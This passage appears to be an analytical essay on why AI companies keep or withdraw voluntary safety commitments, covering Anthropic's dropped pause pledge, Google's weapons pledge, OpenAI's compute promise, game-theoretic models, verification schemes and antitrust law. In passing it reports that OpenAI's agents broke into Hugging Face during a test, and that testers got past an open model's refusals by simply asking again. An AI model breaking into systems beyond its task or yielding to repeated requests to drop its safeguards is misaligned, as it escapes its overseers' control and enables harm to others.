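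Anthropic replaced the pause with two kinds of document. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, the company must explain how dangerous it thinks its models are, including some it uses only internally, and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. If that case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission, must approve the report. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals, such as keeping central records of all important AI development work and researching much stronger security. The company will publicly grade itself on these goals but says they are not hard commitments.

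Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Some changes tightened it, such as one in April that gave the Trust the power to ask for outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Others loosened it. In July the company stopped promising to show the full reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and promised instead to show them to at least 200 employees. In the July text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also says that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy's other terms don't cover. This is much weaker than the 2023 promise, because the company could consider a pause, decide against it and still keep its word.

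### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued mainly that if it stopped while others went on, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

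A pause would have removed the danger from Anthropic's next models, but it would also have given up whatever Anthropic's presence at the frontier does to make other companies' models safer. The argument against pausing works only if the second effect is larger. Nobody has measured either, and a company that profits from staying at the frontier has an obvious reason to believe that its presence there makes other models much safer. Still, Karnofsky expects that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, and it is hard to imagine that none would.

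Anthropic had also hoped its thresholds would help bring about regulation. When a model crossed one, the company would show governments the evidence and urge them to act. Anthropic now says the evidence turned out to be too ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

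A pause on evidence like that might have persuaded nobody. Karnofsky thinks it would have made Anthropic look alarmist and helped its rivals recruit and raise money. Williams and Freund, however, argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously. In Fearon's terms, the company would have been sinking costs, because it would have given up revenue that a company without real fears would want to keep. Calling the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report while continuing to sell the model is a much less costly signal, and Williams and Freund doubt that it would provoke the same reaction.

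The argument about perverse incentives is the most persuasive of the three. Karnofsky saw no plausible way for Anthropic to defend its weights against state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar. Anyone at Anthropic judging whether a model had crossed the threshold would have known that saying yes could halt the business. The exception for competitors had a similar flaw, because Anthropic could use it only by arguing that its own models added little risk, whether or not that was true.

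This is a good reason not to let a company decide when its own heavy penalty applies. It is a weaker reason to remove the penalty, since an outside judge would also have reduced the temptation. The penalty had also been doing some good, since by Anthropic's own account the old policy led it to build better classifiers for blocking help with chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz worries that a company which no longer has to stop will invest less in being ready. Anthropic hopes that the embarrassment of missing a published goal will have the same effect as the penalty, but it has had little time to find out.

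### Did people rely on the promise?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy committed the company in advance so that it could not back out later. In remarks that Mowshowitz collects, Habryka adds that some of them said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. He also points to an old online argument in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger now says he was describing what the conditions were and never claimed that they would not change.

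Karnofsky replies that escape clauses had been part of the idea from the beginning. He helped METR develop it in 2023, and when METR first described such policies, it suggested that developers leave themselves room to continue if less careful rivals were rushing ahead, provided they said so openly. He is right about the general idea, but Anthropic did not take up the suggestion in its own first version, apart from its emergency exception, and in a footnote it refused to let rivals' behaviour excuse its own. In its submission to the British government, Anthropic described the policy as one "we are unilaterally adopting". Someone who had read only Anthropic's documents in 2023 would have had little reason to think that the promise depended on what competitors did.

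Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, made the most specific accusations about what Anthropic had gained. He said the company and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who worried about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to consider binding ones. He thought it plausible that the promise had also helped attract investors, but could not confirm it.

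Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, answered him point by point. He agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment, though he thought the earlier impression that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more. He disputed the claim about regulation, because the commitments were meant to show lawmakers that such rules could work. He would not discuss fundraising. He also wrote that the company's early text and many statements by its employees had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they proved to be. He said this showed "pretty poor judgement" and included himself among those who had acted poorly.

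Thomas had little to gain by admitting this, which makes it the best evidence that Anthropic gave a misleading impression. The evidence that people made important decisions because of that impression is weaker. Karnofsky accepts that there is probably some truth in the claim, but says he has seen surprisingly few details of who promised what to whom and who acted on it. People rarely record why they took a job or dropped an objection, so the lack of detail doesn't show that few relied on the promise, only that nobody can say how many did.

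Several critics did not want Anthropic to keep the promise. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it, but he also thought people who break promises should be held accountable even when breaking them is sensible. Mowshowitz took a similar view and gave Anthropic credit for admitting the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its rule. If developers faced no consequences for well-argued withdrawals, they could make promises they did not expect to keep, benefit from the trust those promises brought, and later produce a good argument for leaving.

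Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the change and became more positive. They compare three things Anthropic could have done. It could have kept the promise and actually paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and then used its exception, which would have tempted it to understate the danger. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and added other measures, which is the option they prefer. They were less troubled than others partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also criticize the company for evaluating its own work, and say it could have promised more without waiting for anyone, such as a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for its safety goals.

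### What it cost Anthropic

The clearest loss was that some people stopped believing Anthropic when it used the word "commitment". Soon after the change, Thomas wrote that the company was now committed to reporting on the risks of its internal models. Habryka objected that nobody could hold the company to this, and suggested "intending" as the honest word. Mowshowitz agreed. Ruben Bloom, who works with Habryka, said that Anthropic staff had reassured him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier, and had later reassured him by pointing to the policy. He said both assurances had now failed. Downs and Jones would expect this kind of damage, because it mostly affects promises of the same sort made under the same competitive pressure.

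Observers also differed in how much trust they lost. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of all the leading developers, said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. He had not, so he had no trust to lose. One reader of Mowshowitz's blog complained that people were punishing Anthropic more for breaking safety promises than they punished OpenAI for laughing at the idea of safety. Guzman's model predicts this, since people had expected more of Anthropic. That is a problem for anyone who wants developers to make promises, because the most trusted developer has the most to lose by making one it may have to drop.

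It is much harder to tell whether the loss of trust hurt Anthropic's business, because a bigger story broke the same week. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, was demanding that Anthropic drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February, three days after the new policy took effect, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Some customers surely left Anthropic that week and many more arrived, but most of them did so because of the quarrel with the government. Even Mowshowitz, in a long complaint about broken promises, gave the company credit for standing up to the Pentagon.

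Large customers don't seem to have been put off for long, if they noticed at all. Anthropic has since announced an alliance with the accounting firm KPMG that makes Claude available to all of KPMG's more than 276,000 employees. An accounting firm buys a model for its work on tax and audits, and it may never have cared whether Anthropic would stop training the next one. There is also no clear evidence of how investors reacted, because Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in February 2026.

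Resignations are just as hard to interpret. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February, two weeks before the change became public. His open letter described how hard it was to act on one's values, but did not mention the policy. Thomas says that drafts close to the final version had been widely visible inside the company for at least three months, so staff who objected could have left well before the announcement without saying why. Alternatively, employees who had watched the new policy develop for a year may have got used to it.

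Regulators had little to act on, because California's law, in force for almost eight weeks, lets a developer rewrite its framework, and Anthropic did so openly and gave its reasons. Williams and Freund worried more that other developers might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules without adding anything in return. That had not clearly happened by the summer. Google DeepMind's revision in April tightened its security standard, and OpenAI said in May that its existing framework was still the foundation of its approach. Both companies already had, or had once had, terms that took account of what rivals did, so they may not have needed Anthropic's change as an excuse.

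### Google's pledge on weapons

Google's promise was older, and the company gave up a military contract when it made it. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, which helped the American military analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms.

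On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles with new ones that had no such list but promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote in a blog post that there was now a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Like Anthropic a year later, Google treated competition as a change of circumstances. But its competitors were partly foreign states, and it made no claim, at least none that outsiders could test, that keeping the pledge would make the world less safe.

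Human rights organisations criticised the decision, and some employees complained on internal message boards, but there was no protest on the scale of the one in 2018. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by more than 7% the next day. Alphabet had also published its quarterly results on 4 February, reporting slower growth in its cloud business than investors had hoped for and a plan to spend $75 billion on equipment that year. Those two announcements easily explain the fall without any reaction to the decision.

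It is not much clearer what Google gained by dropping its pledge. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million for AI work, and in December chose its Gemini model for a new system available to all military staff. But OpenAI had won a contract of the same size in June, and xAI and Anthropic won theirs in July, even though Anthropic had kept its limits on weapons and surveillance. Dropping the pledge may have made the Pentagon more comfortable buying from Google, but Google might have won the work anyway.

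The contrast with 2018 suggests that the harm a decision like this does to a company depends a good deal on how easily staff can resist it. In 2018 Google was competing hard for engineers, and the protesters had a particular contract to oppose. By 2025 it had cut thousands of jobs and dismissed dozens of employees who had protested against its work for the Israeli government. The change to its principles had also not led to any particular weapon that employees could refuse to build.

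### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI never announced that it was withdrawing from a commitment. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, to use over four years. Ten months later both leaders resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research, as Goldman (2024) reported.

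The following week Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quoted people familiar with the team's work who said the team never received the computing power it was promised. Quartz's summary of the same reporting adds that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for the specialised chips that run AI models, and that its allocation never came close to 20%. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at between 1% and 2%, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

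These percentages may not all measure the same thing. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and had 400 a year later. The promise was for 20 units, which would be 5% of the new total. Many people remembered it as 20% of everything OpenAI had, which would by then be 80 units, and OpenAI did little to correct them. The wording also left the timing open. If OpenAI had meant to spread the 20 units evenly over the four years, the team should have had about four by the time it closed. But if the team had received only one, OpenAI could still have said that the other 19 would come later, so strictly nobody could have proved the promise broken before July 2027.

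The insiders' account is still believable, because several of them gave it and the people best placed to know were leaving. When Leike resigned, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) named eleven people who left OpenAI that year, including Leike and two co-founders, Sutskever and John Schulman. Leike and Schulman, both senior researchers, went to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

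That is the most concrete loss in any of these cases, but the missing computing power was not its only cause. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's support, dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, then brought him back within five days. Sutskever was rarely seen at the company afterwards and might well have left even if the team had received all the computing power it asked for. Investors were still willing to fund OpenAI, which raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion.

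### How many promises did companies keep?

A broken promise becomes public in this way only if an insider talks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how much an outsider could establish without such help. They divided the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched the public documents of all 16 signatories for evidence that each company had kept them. Two researchers scored every question independently and agreed on about three quarters of the 480 answers. The whole team settled the rest.

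The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, also scored much higher than the rest. The largest developers were the most likely to join both the pledge and the forum, and they already had safety teams that published their work, so these differences don't show that either one improved anyone's behaviour.

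Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. (One passage of the paper gives the average as 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit only the lower figure.) Companies did best on labelling AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92%, partly because those that make no image or sound models passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%.

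A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of action, so a company that scored zero may still have done something. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft in detail. Some of the eleven may protect their weights very well, and others train few models of their own and have little to protect. The low score is mainly evidence that the commitments gave outsiders no way to check compliance. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody had set up a way to monitor whether companies were carrying them out.

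High scores also need to be read with care, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was doing something contradictory elsewhere. OpenAI therefore passed on "advancing AI safety research" in the year that it dissolved its superalignment team, although it failed on whether it empowered its trust and safety staff. The pass was fair on that criterion, since OpenAI did a good deal of safety research. But a developer could rank first while failing to give its own researchers the chips it had promised them, because the shortfall appears in no public document.

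A company that wants to be rid of a promise may prefer to break it quietly rather than withdraw openly. Suppose that withdrawing openly does the company 3 units of harm through lost trust, and that being caught in a secret failure does 8, because others punish it more severely. If the company thinks the chance of discovery is below three in eight, it will expect to lose less by saying nothing. Anthropic withdrew openly and received weeks of detailed criticism, much of it quoting its own text. Had it left the pause commitment in place and interpreted its ambiguous tests generously, most of those critics would have had nothing to quote.

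OpenAI's experience shows why quietly dropping a commitment is riskier than it looks to the people who choose to do it. A team that is waiting for promised chips knows they haven't arrived, and its members can resign, talk to reporters and join a competitor. Exposure is much less likely when no particular employees are waiting for the company to keep its promise, as with many of the White House commitments, or when only a few people know whether the company has kept it.

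## How do speed, secrecy and the number of rivals change the incentive to withdraw?

AI developers can respond to a rival's withdrawal much faster than navies could, which ought to make their promises easier to keep. But a developer can hide a breach for months, and it has several close rivals, some of which have promised nothing. A promise is also easier to keep when rivals make it too, but American competition law discourages developers from agreeing with one another to slow down.

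### Months instead of years

A battleship took about four years to build, and in 1935 Britain did not expect Germany to reach the agreement's limit before 1942. OpenAI's GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, according to *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that the training time of leading models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also calculates that a run longer than about nine months isn't worth starting, because a company that waited could overtake it with better chips and methods. On current trends, training runs would reach that length in about 2027, though Epoch's range is 2025 to 2029.

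A rival that wants to respond also needs chips. Lee estimated in December 2025 that one Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do around 70 training runs the size of GPT-4's in the time the original took. Today's leading models need far more computing power than GPT-4 did, so a rival might have to interrupt its other work to respond, but it would not have to build new facilities first, as a navy without enough shipyards would.

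The leading American developers are almost level. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index of overall ability, with Google's Gemini 4 close behind. Less than three weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record.

Models with open weights, which anyone can download, are a few months behind closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first performed as well. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January at four months.

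The British government's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that, for hacking ability alone, open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier this summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for a newer Chinese model. All these estimates compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the leaders' real advantage could be larger.

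A developer that stopped alone for three months might therefore find that a free Chinese model had caught up with its best public one. Developers can evidently manage shorter stops. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to work on security and alignment. OpenAI paused training in the summer after its AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test, as Sam Altman recalled in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both stops are weak evidence about the old pause commitment, which Karnofsky thought might have required Anthropic to wait for years.

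### How long a breach has to stay ahead

In the repeated game, a party that leaves gains only until its rivals respond, so leaving is worth more the longer they take. With the earlier payoffs (3 a year for mutual restraint, 5 for racing alone and 1 for mutual racing) and a discount factor of 0.6, staying for ever is worth 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5. If rivals respond after one year, leaving is worth 5 + 0.6 × 1/(1 − 0.6) = 6.5, so the party stays. If they respond after two years, the party collects the 5 twice and leaving is worth 5 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.36 × 1/(1 − 0.6) = 8.9, so it leaves.

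More generally, if rivals take T years to respond, a party stays only if

δ^T ≥ (g − c)/(g − d)

With these numbers the right-hand side is 0.5, so at a δ of 0.6 the promise holds for any delay T up to about 16 months. T includes both the time rivals take to notice a violation and the time they take to catch up. A navy that needed two years to discover a secret battleship and four to build its own would take six years, far over the limit. If an AI developer trained a forbidden model, rivals learned of it at release five months later, and they needed another five months to train an equivalent, the delay would be ten months, well under the limit. Fast AI development can therefore keep a promise stable even when rivals take months to notice a violation.

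But speed also makes each month of lead more valuable. OpenAI recently published figures showing how well 13 of its models predict unseen computer code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The figures come from one company and one collection of its own code, so other developers and other skills may not have sped up as much. But if faster progress raised the yearly gain from racing alone from 5 to 9, the longest delay the promise could survive would fall from 16 months to about seven, making the ten-month breach worthwhile.

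A lead might also never close. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that he fears AI is starting to build its own successors. If so, a developer that gets ahead could use its better model to pull further ahead. In the earlier example, with a gain of 5 and a response after one year, leaving becomes the better choice once the leaver has more than a one in six chance of keeping the 5 for ever. A developer that believes its lead would be decisive has little reason to fear punishment afterwards, much as Hitler had little reason to fear losing future naval treaties.

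### What outsiders can verify

British naval attachés could see German hulls, even if they couldn't weigh them. Outsiders can see AI data centres too, and Epoch estimates their computing power. But a developer can use the same building to train one large model, run thousands of small experiments or answer customers' questions, and it looks much the same from outside in each case.

Testers learn much more once a company has released a model. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, and that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. The British institute found that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, testers only had to ask again a few times to get it to comply.

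Before release, testers depend on the developer's cooperation. The main American testing agreements are voluntary. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the June executive order gives no purpose for early access beyond deciding whether a model is covered. Outsiders know least about the models a company uses only internally, which may be the ones that most speed up its research. Outsiders learned how sharply OpenAI's training results had improved in early 2026 only because the company chose to publish them months later.

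The proposal that has advanced furthest is to place outside evaluators inside the companies. Amodei suggested in September that every leading developer give a team from an organisation such as METR ongoing access like an employee's. The team would check whether the company was keeping its commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. He compares these evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did, and had begun by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The outside auditors required by the White House Accord could do part of this work, depending on how much they see and how often.

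In the ten-month example, an evaluator who noticed the forbidden run on its first day and made it public would cut the delay to five months, the time rivals need to train their own model. That is under the seven-month limit, so the developer would do better to keep its promise even at the higher gain of 9. An evaluator who could tell only the company's managers would not change the calculation, because rivals would still not learn of the run until release.

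Another proposal, from Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), is for AI chips to occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Developers would keep records of their declared training runs, and inspectors would check snapshots from a sample of chips against those records.

The sample could be small. If a secret run used 5% of a company's chips, a random sample of 22 chips would have about a two-in-three chance of including at least one chip from the run (1 − 0.95²² ≈ 0.68). In the repeated game with a gain of 5 and a δ of 0.6, a two-in-three chance of discovery each year is just enough to make staying worthwhile. But the inspectors would need to know where all the company's chips were, and the chips would need a tamper-proof way to save the snapshots.

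Checking chips can show that a company trained a large model, but not whether the company's safeguards are good enough, which many safety promises depend on. Someone has to test and judge the safeguards, and a developer and its inspectors may disagree in good faith. A promise not to train models above a certain size is easier to verify than a promise to train safely, but it is a cruder way to prevent harm.

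### More than two competitors

Britain and Germany each had one partner to watch under the 1935 agreement. A developer today has at least three or four American rivals near the frontier and several Chinese ones close behind. Z.ai, which makes GLM, signed the 2024 Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu, but no Chinese company is part of the White House Accord.

Reciprocity also weakens in a larger group, as it does in treaties with many members. If one of six developers withdraws and starts racing, the other five can race in response only by giving up their restraint towards one another. They may prefer to tolerate one defector, and each knows that the others may also tolerate a second.

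In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the effect of extra competitors. Each of n teams has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures how much the teams dislike each other's victories.

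Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A slightly higher s makes a team's own victory safer, but a team wins only one time in n. It also makes the team a little more likely to lose to a rival, which costs it es. The two effects balance when

s = μ/(ne)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If the teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), two teams take every precaution and the danger disappears, but with five it is still 60%.

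Less intuitively, the danger increases when teams know one another's skill. The leader can then sustain a safety level of only Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. If it takes more care than that, the runner-up does better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With μ and e at 1, the average chance of disaster rises to 67% for two teams and 83% for five. In this model, the leader in a near tie like the one in late 2026 can take almost no care without giving the runner-up a reason to do this.

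Verification isn't necessarily dangerous, because it can provide a different kind of information from the kind in the model. The teams in the model learn how far ahead their rivals are, and so how much safety they must give up to win. An evaluator inside a company can reveal whether that company is still keeping its promise, which gives its rivals a reason to keep theirs. Public benchmarks now show a great deal about who is ahead, but outsiders know much less about who is being careful.

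The model also leaves out much that might favour safety. It has a single race with a single winner, whereas real developers share a market and compete again with each release. Customers and staff may also reward safety. Amodei says that when recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asked them to give that reason to the companies they had turned down, and those companies soon became more interested in the practice. He has an obvious reason to believe in this effect, but the effect is plausible, and it would reduce what developers give up by putting safety first.

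Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a more hopeful conclusion about governments in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They assume that superintelligent AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and understand this. They argue that these assumptions, which are often used to justify a race, also make one very dangerous, because a rival might attack to prevent its own defeat and the winner might lose control of the AI. A state that understood these dangers would prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone, and would race only for fear that others were racing. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma.

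In the earlier game, suppose the dangers cut the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 2, while mutual restraint still brings 3, mutual racing 1 and restraint against a racing rival 0. A government should then hold back in any one year if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. A single rival that is 80% reliable easily meets that threshold. But if one racer is enough to spoil the agreement and each rival acts independently, three such rivals would all hold back only 51% of the time, and four only 41%, which is below the threshold. Adding competitors can therefore break an agreement that all of them want. The argument for restraint also fails for any government that thinks it can control the AI it builds, because it would still expect a payoff of 5 for racing alone.

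China is the hardest part of the problem for American developers. Amodei still opposes a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A pact among American companies could probably survive a short slowdown, since China has far less computing power and it is harder to move ahead than to follow a leader's methods. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. But a lead of a few months gives the Americans only limited time, and they have few ways to check what Chinese developers do in their own data centres. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is much less than the exchange of building plans that Britain and Germany agreed in 1937.

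### Why competitors can't simply agree

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against a mutual agreement to slow down or pause.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against the harm to competition, but they usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal whatever the reasons for it. A joint pause could count as one, because the developers would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

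Safety may not be an adequate defence even if a court weighs the benefits. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of their work. The court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that judges might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevented a catastrophe, but a company relying on that would risk years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

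A company's legal risk depends on how the pause is arranged. A company that pauses on its own has made no agreement and is fairly safe. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which one developer's failed safety test would oblige others to pause work on similar models. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor would be easier to defend than a direct pact, but one company's failure would still restrict another's output. Commitments, inspections and penalties for leaving would make a pause more credible, but would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an agreement.

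In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (AP, 2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers. Whatever its merits, the case gives other companies a reason to be careful about endorsing a rival's call for restraint.

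Legal risk also changes the incentive to leave an existing agreement. With a δ of 0.6 and rivals that respond after a year, staying was worth 7.5 and leaving 6.5. If membership brings an expected legal bill of more than 0.4 a year, leaving becomes the better choice. Under American law, a company that openly withdraws from an unlawful agreement is generally not liable for what the others do afterwards, which can give it another reason to leave. The banks that left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance had been accused of taking part in an unlawful agreement.

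Developers have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, which the administration called "moat-digging", according to a Law360 headline (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". They have reason to be suspicious, because a slowdown agreed among the leading companies could protect their position, and customers could not easily tell whether the companies had paused for safety or for profit.

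A permission narrower than a general antitrust exemption would be easier to defend. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, and proposes that regulators explain when they would weigh a pause's benefits instead of treating it as automatically illegal. An earlier Lawfare article suggested copying the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. A similar exemption would help developers exchange warnings and safety methods, but it would not clearly let them agree to stop training. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring.

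## What terms would make withdrawal slower or more costly?

A developer that wants others to rely on its promise can add terms that make withdrawing slower, more expensive, or impossible without someone else's agreement. AI developers have rarely done so. Treaties and other industries offer plenty of examples of such terms, though each has a weakness that a determined company could exploit.

### Four ways to pay for credibility

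*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the four kinds of costly signal that Quek tested to AI. A company ties its hands by publicly committing to a policy that it would be embarrassed to abandon. It sinks costs by building expensive model-testing facilities. It takes on instalment costs by submitting to continuing verification, for example by accounting for how it uses its chips. It takes on reducible costs by investing in models that are easier to interpret, because it can earn back some of the money if customers prefer them.

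"Decoding Intentions", a 2023 paper that Helen Toner wrote with two other researchers, gives as one example Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model, which was ready in 2022 before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The paper treats the decision as credible evidence of restraint because Anthropic gave up revenue and an early lead. Toner was then on OpenAI's board, and Sam Altman complained to her that the paper criticised his company while praising a competitor. Within weeks, she and other directors dismissed him.

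Holding back Claude in 2022 gave people some information about Anthropic, but it was a sunk cost and did nothing to stop the company from dropping its pause commitment in 2026. Costs paid in instalments make withdrawal more attractive, because a company that withdraws no longer has to pay them. Withdrawal becomes more costly only if the company has tied its hands or has paid a reducible cost, which it can recover only by keeping its word. A public promise ties a company's hands loosely, because nobody knows in advance how much embarrassment breaking it will cause.

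### Notice before a change

The mildest restraint is a notice period before any change that weakens a promise. Neither Anthropic's policy nor California's law requires one. A developer could publish the change 90 days before it takes effect, follow the old rule until then, and respond to comments, much as American federal agencies do when they propose a regulation.

Notice periods work best if rivals have promised equally long ones. Suppose two developers have each promised 90 days' notice. One gives notice on 1 March and is free of its commitment on 30 May. The other gives notice the next morning and is free on 31 May, so the first gains a single day. If the second had promised 180 days, the more careful company would be bound until the end of August, three months longer than its rival. A well-drafted clause would let a developer shorten its own notice period to match that of a rival that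 has announced its departure.

The notice requirement also has to cover changes to the notice clause itself. Otherwise a board could cut the notice period from 90 days to zero one day and drop the promise the next. Because a developer should be free to tighten its rules at once, someone has to decide which changes count as loosening, and a single revision can do both. Anthropic's October 2024 revision was stricter than the original about deleting dangerous models but more lenient about matching rivals.

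Nobody can force a company to respect a notice period it set for itself, but a breach would be obvious even to journalists and staff with no technical knowledge. A legislature could make the period binding by requiring developers to publish changes before they take effect.

An even easier measure is to keep a public record of past promises. On its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* page, Anthropic archives the original wording of safety goals that it has completed or substantially changed. One goal was to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The company met this goal in October, almost three months early. The archive prevents goals from disappearing without notice, as Jiang and colleagues found some climate targets had. It will be more informative when Anthropic has to record a goal that it failed to meet.

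### Someone else's consent

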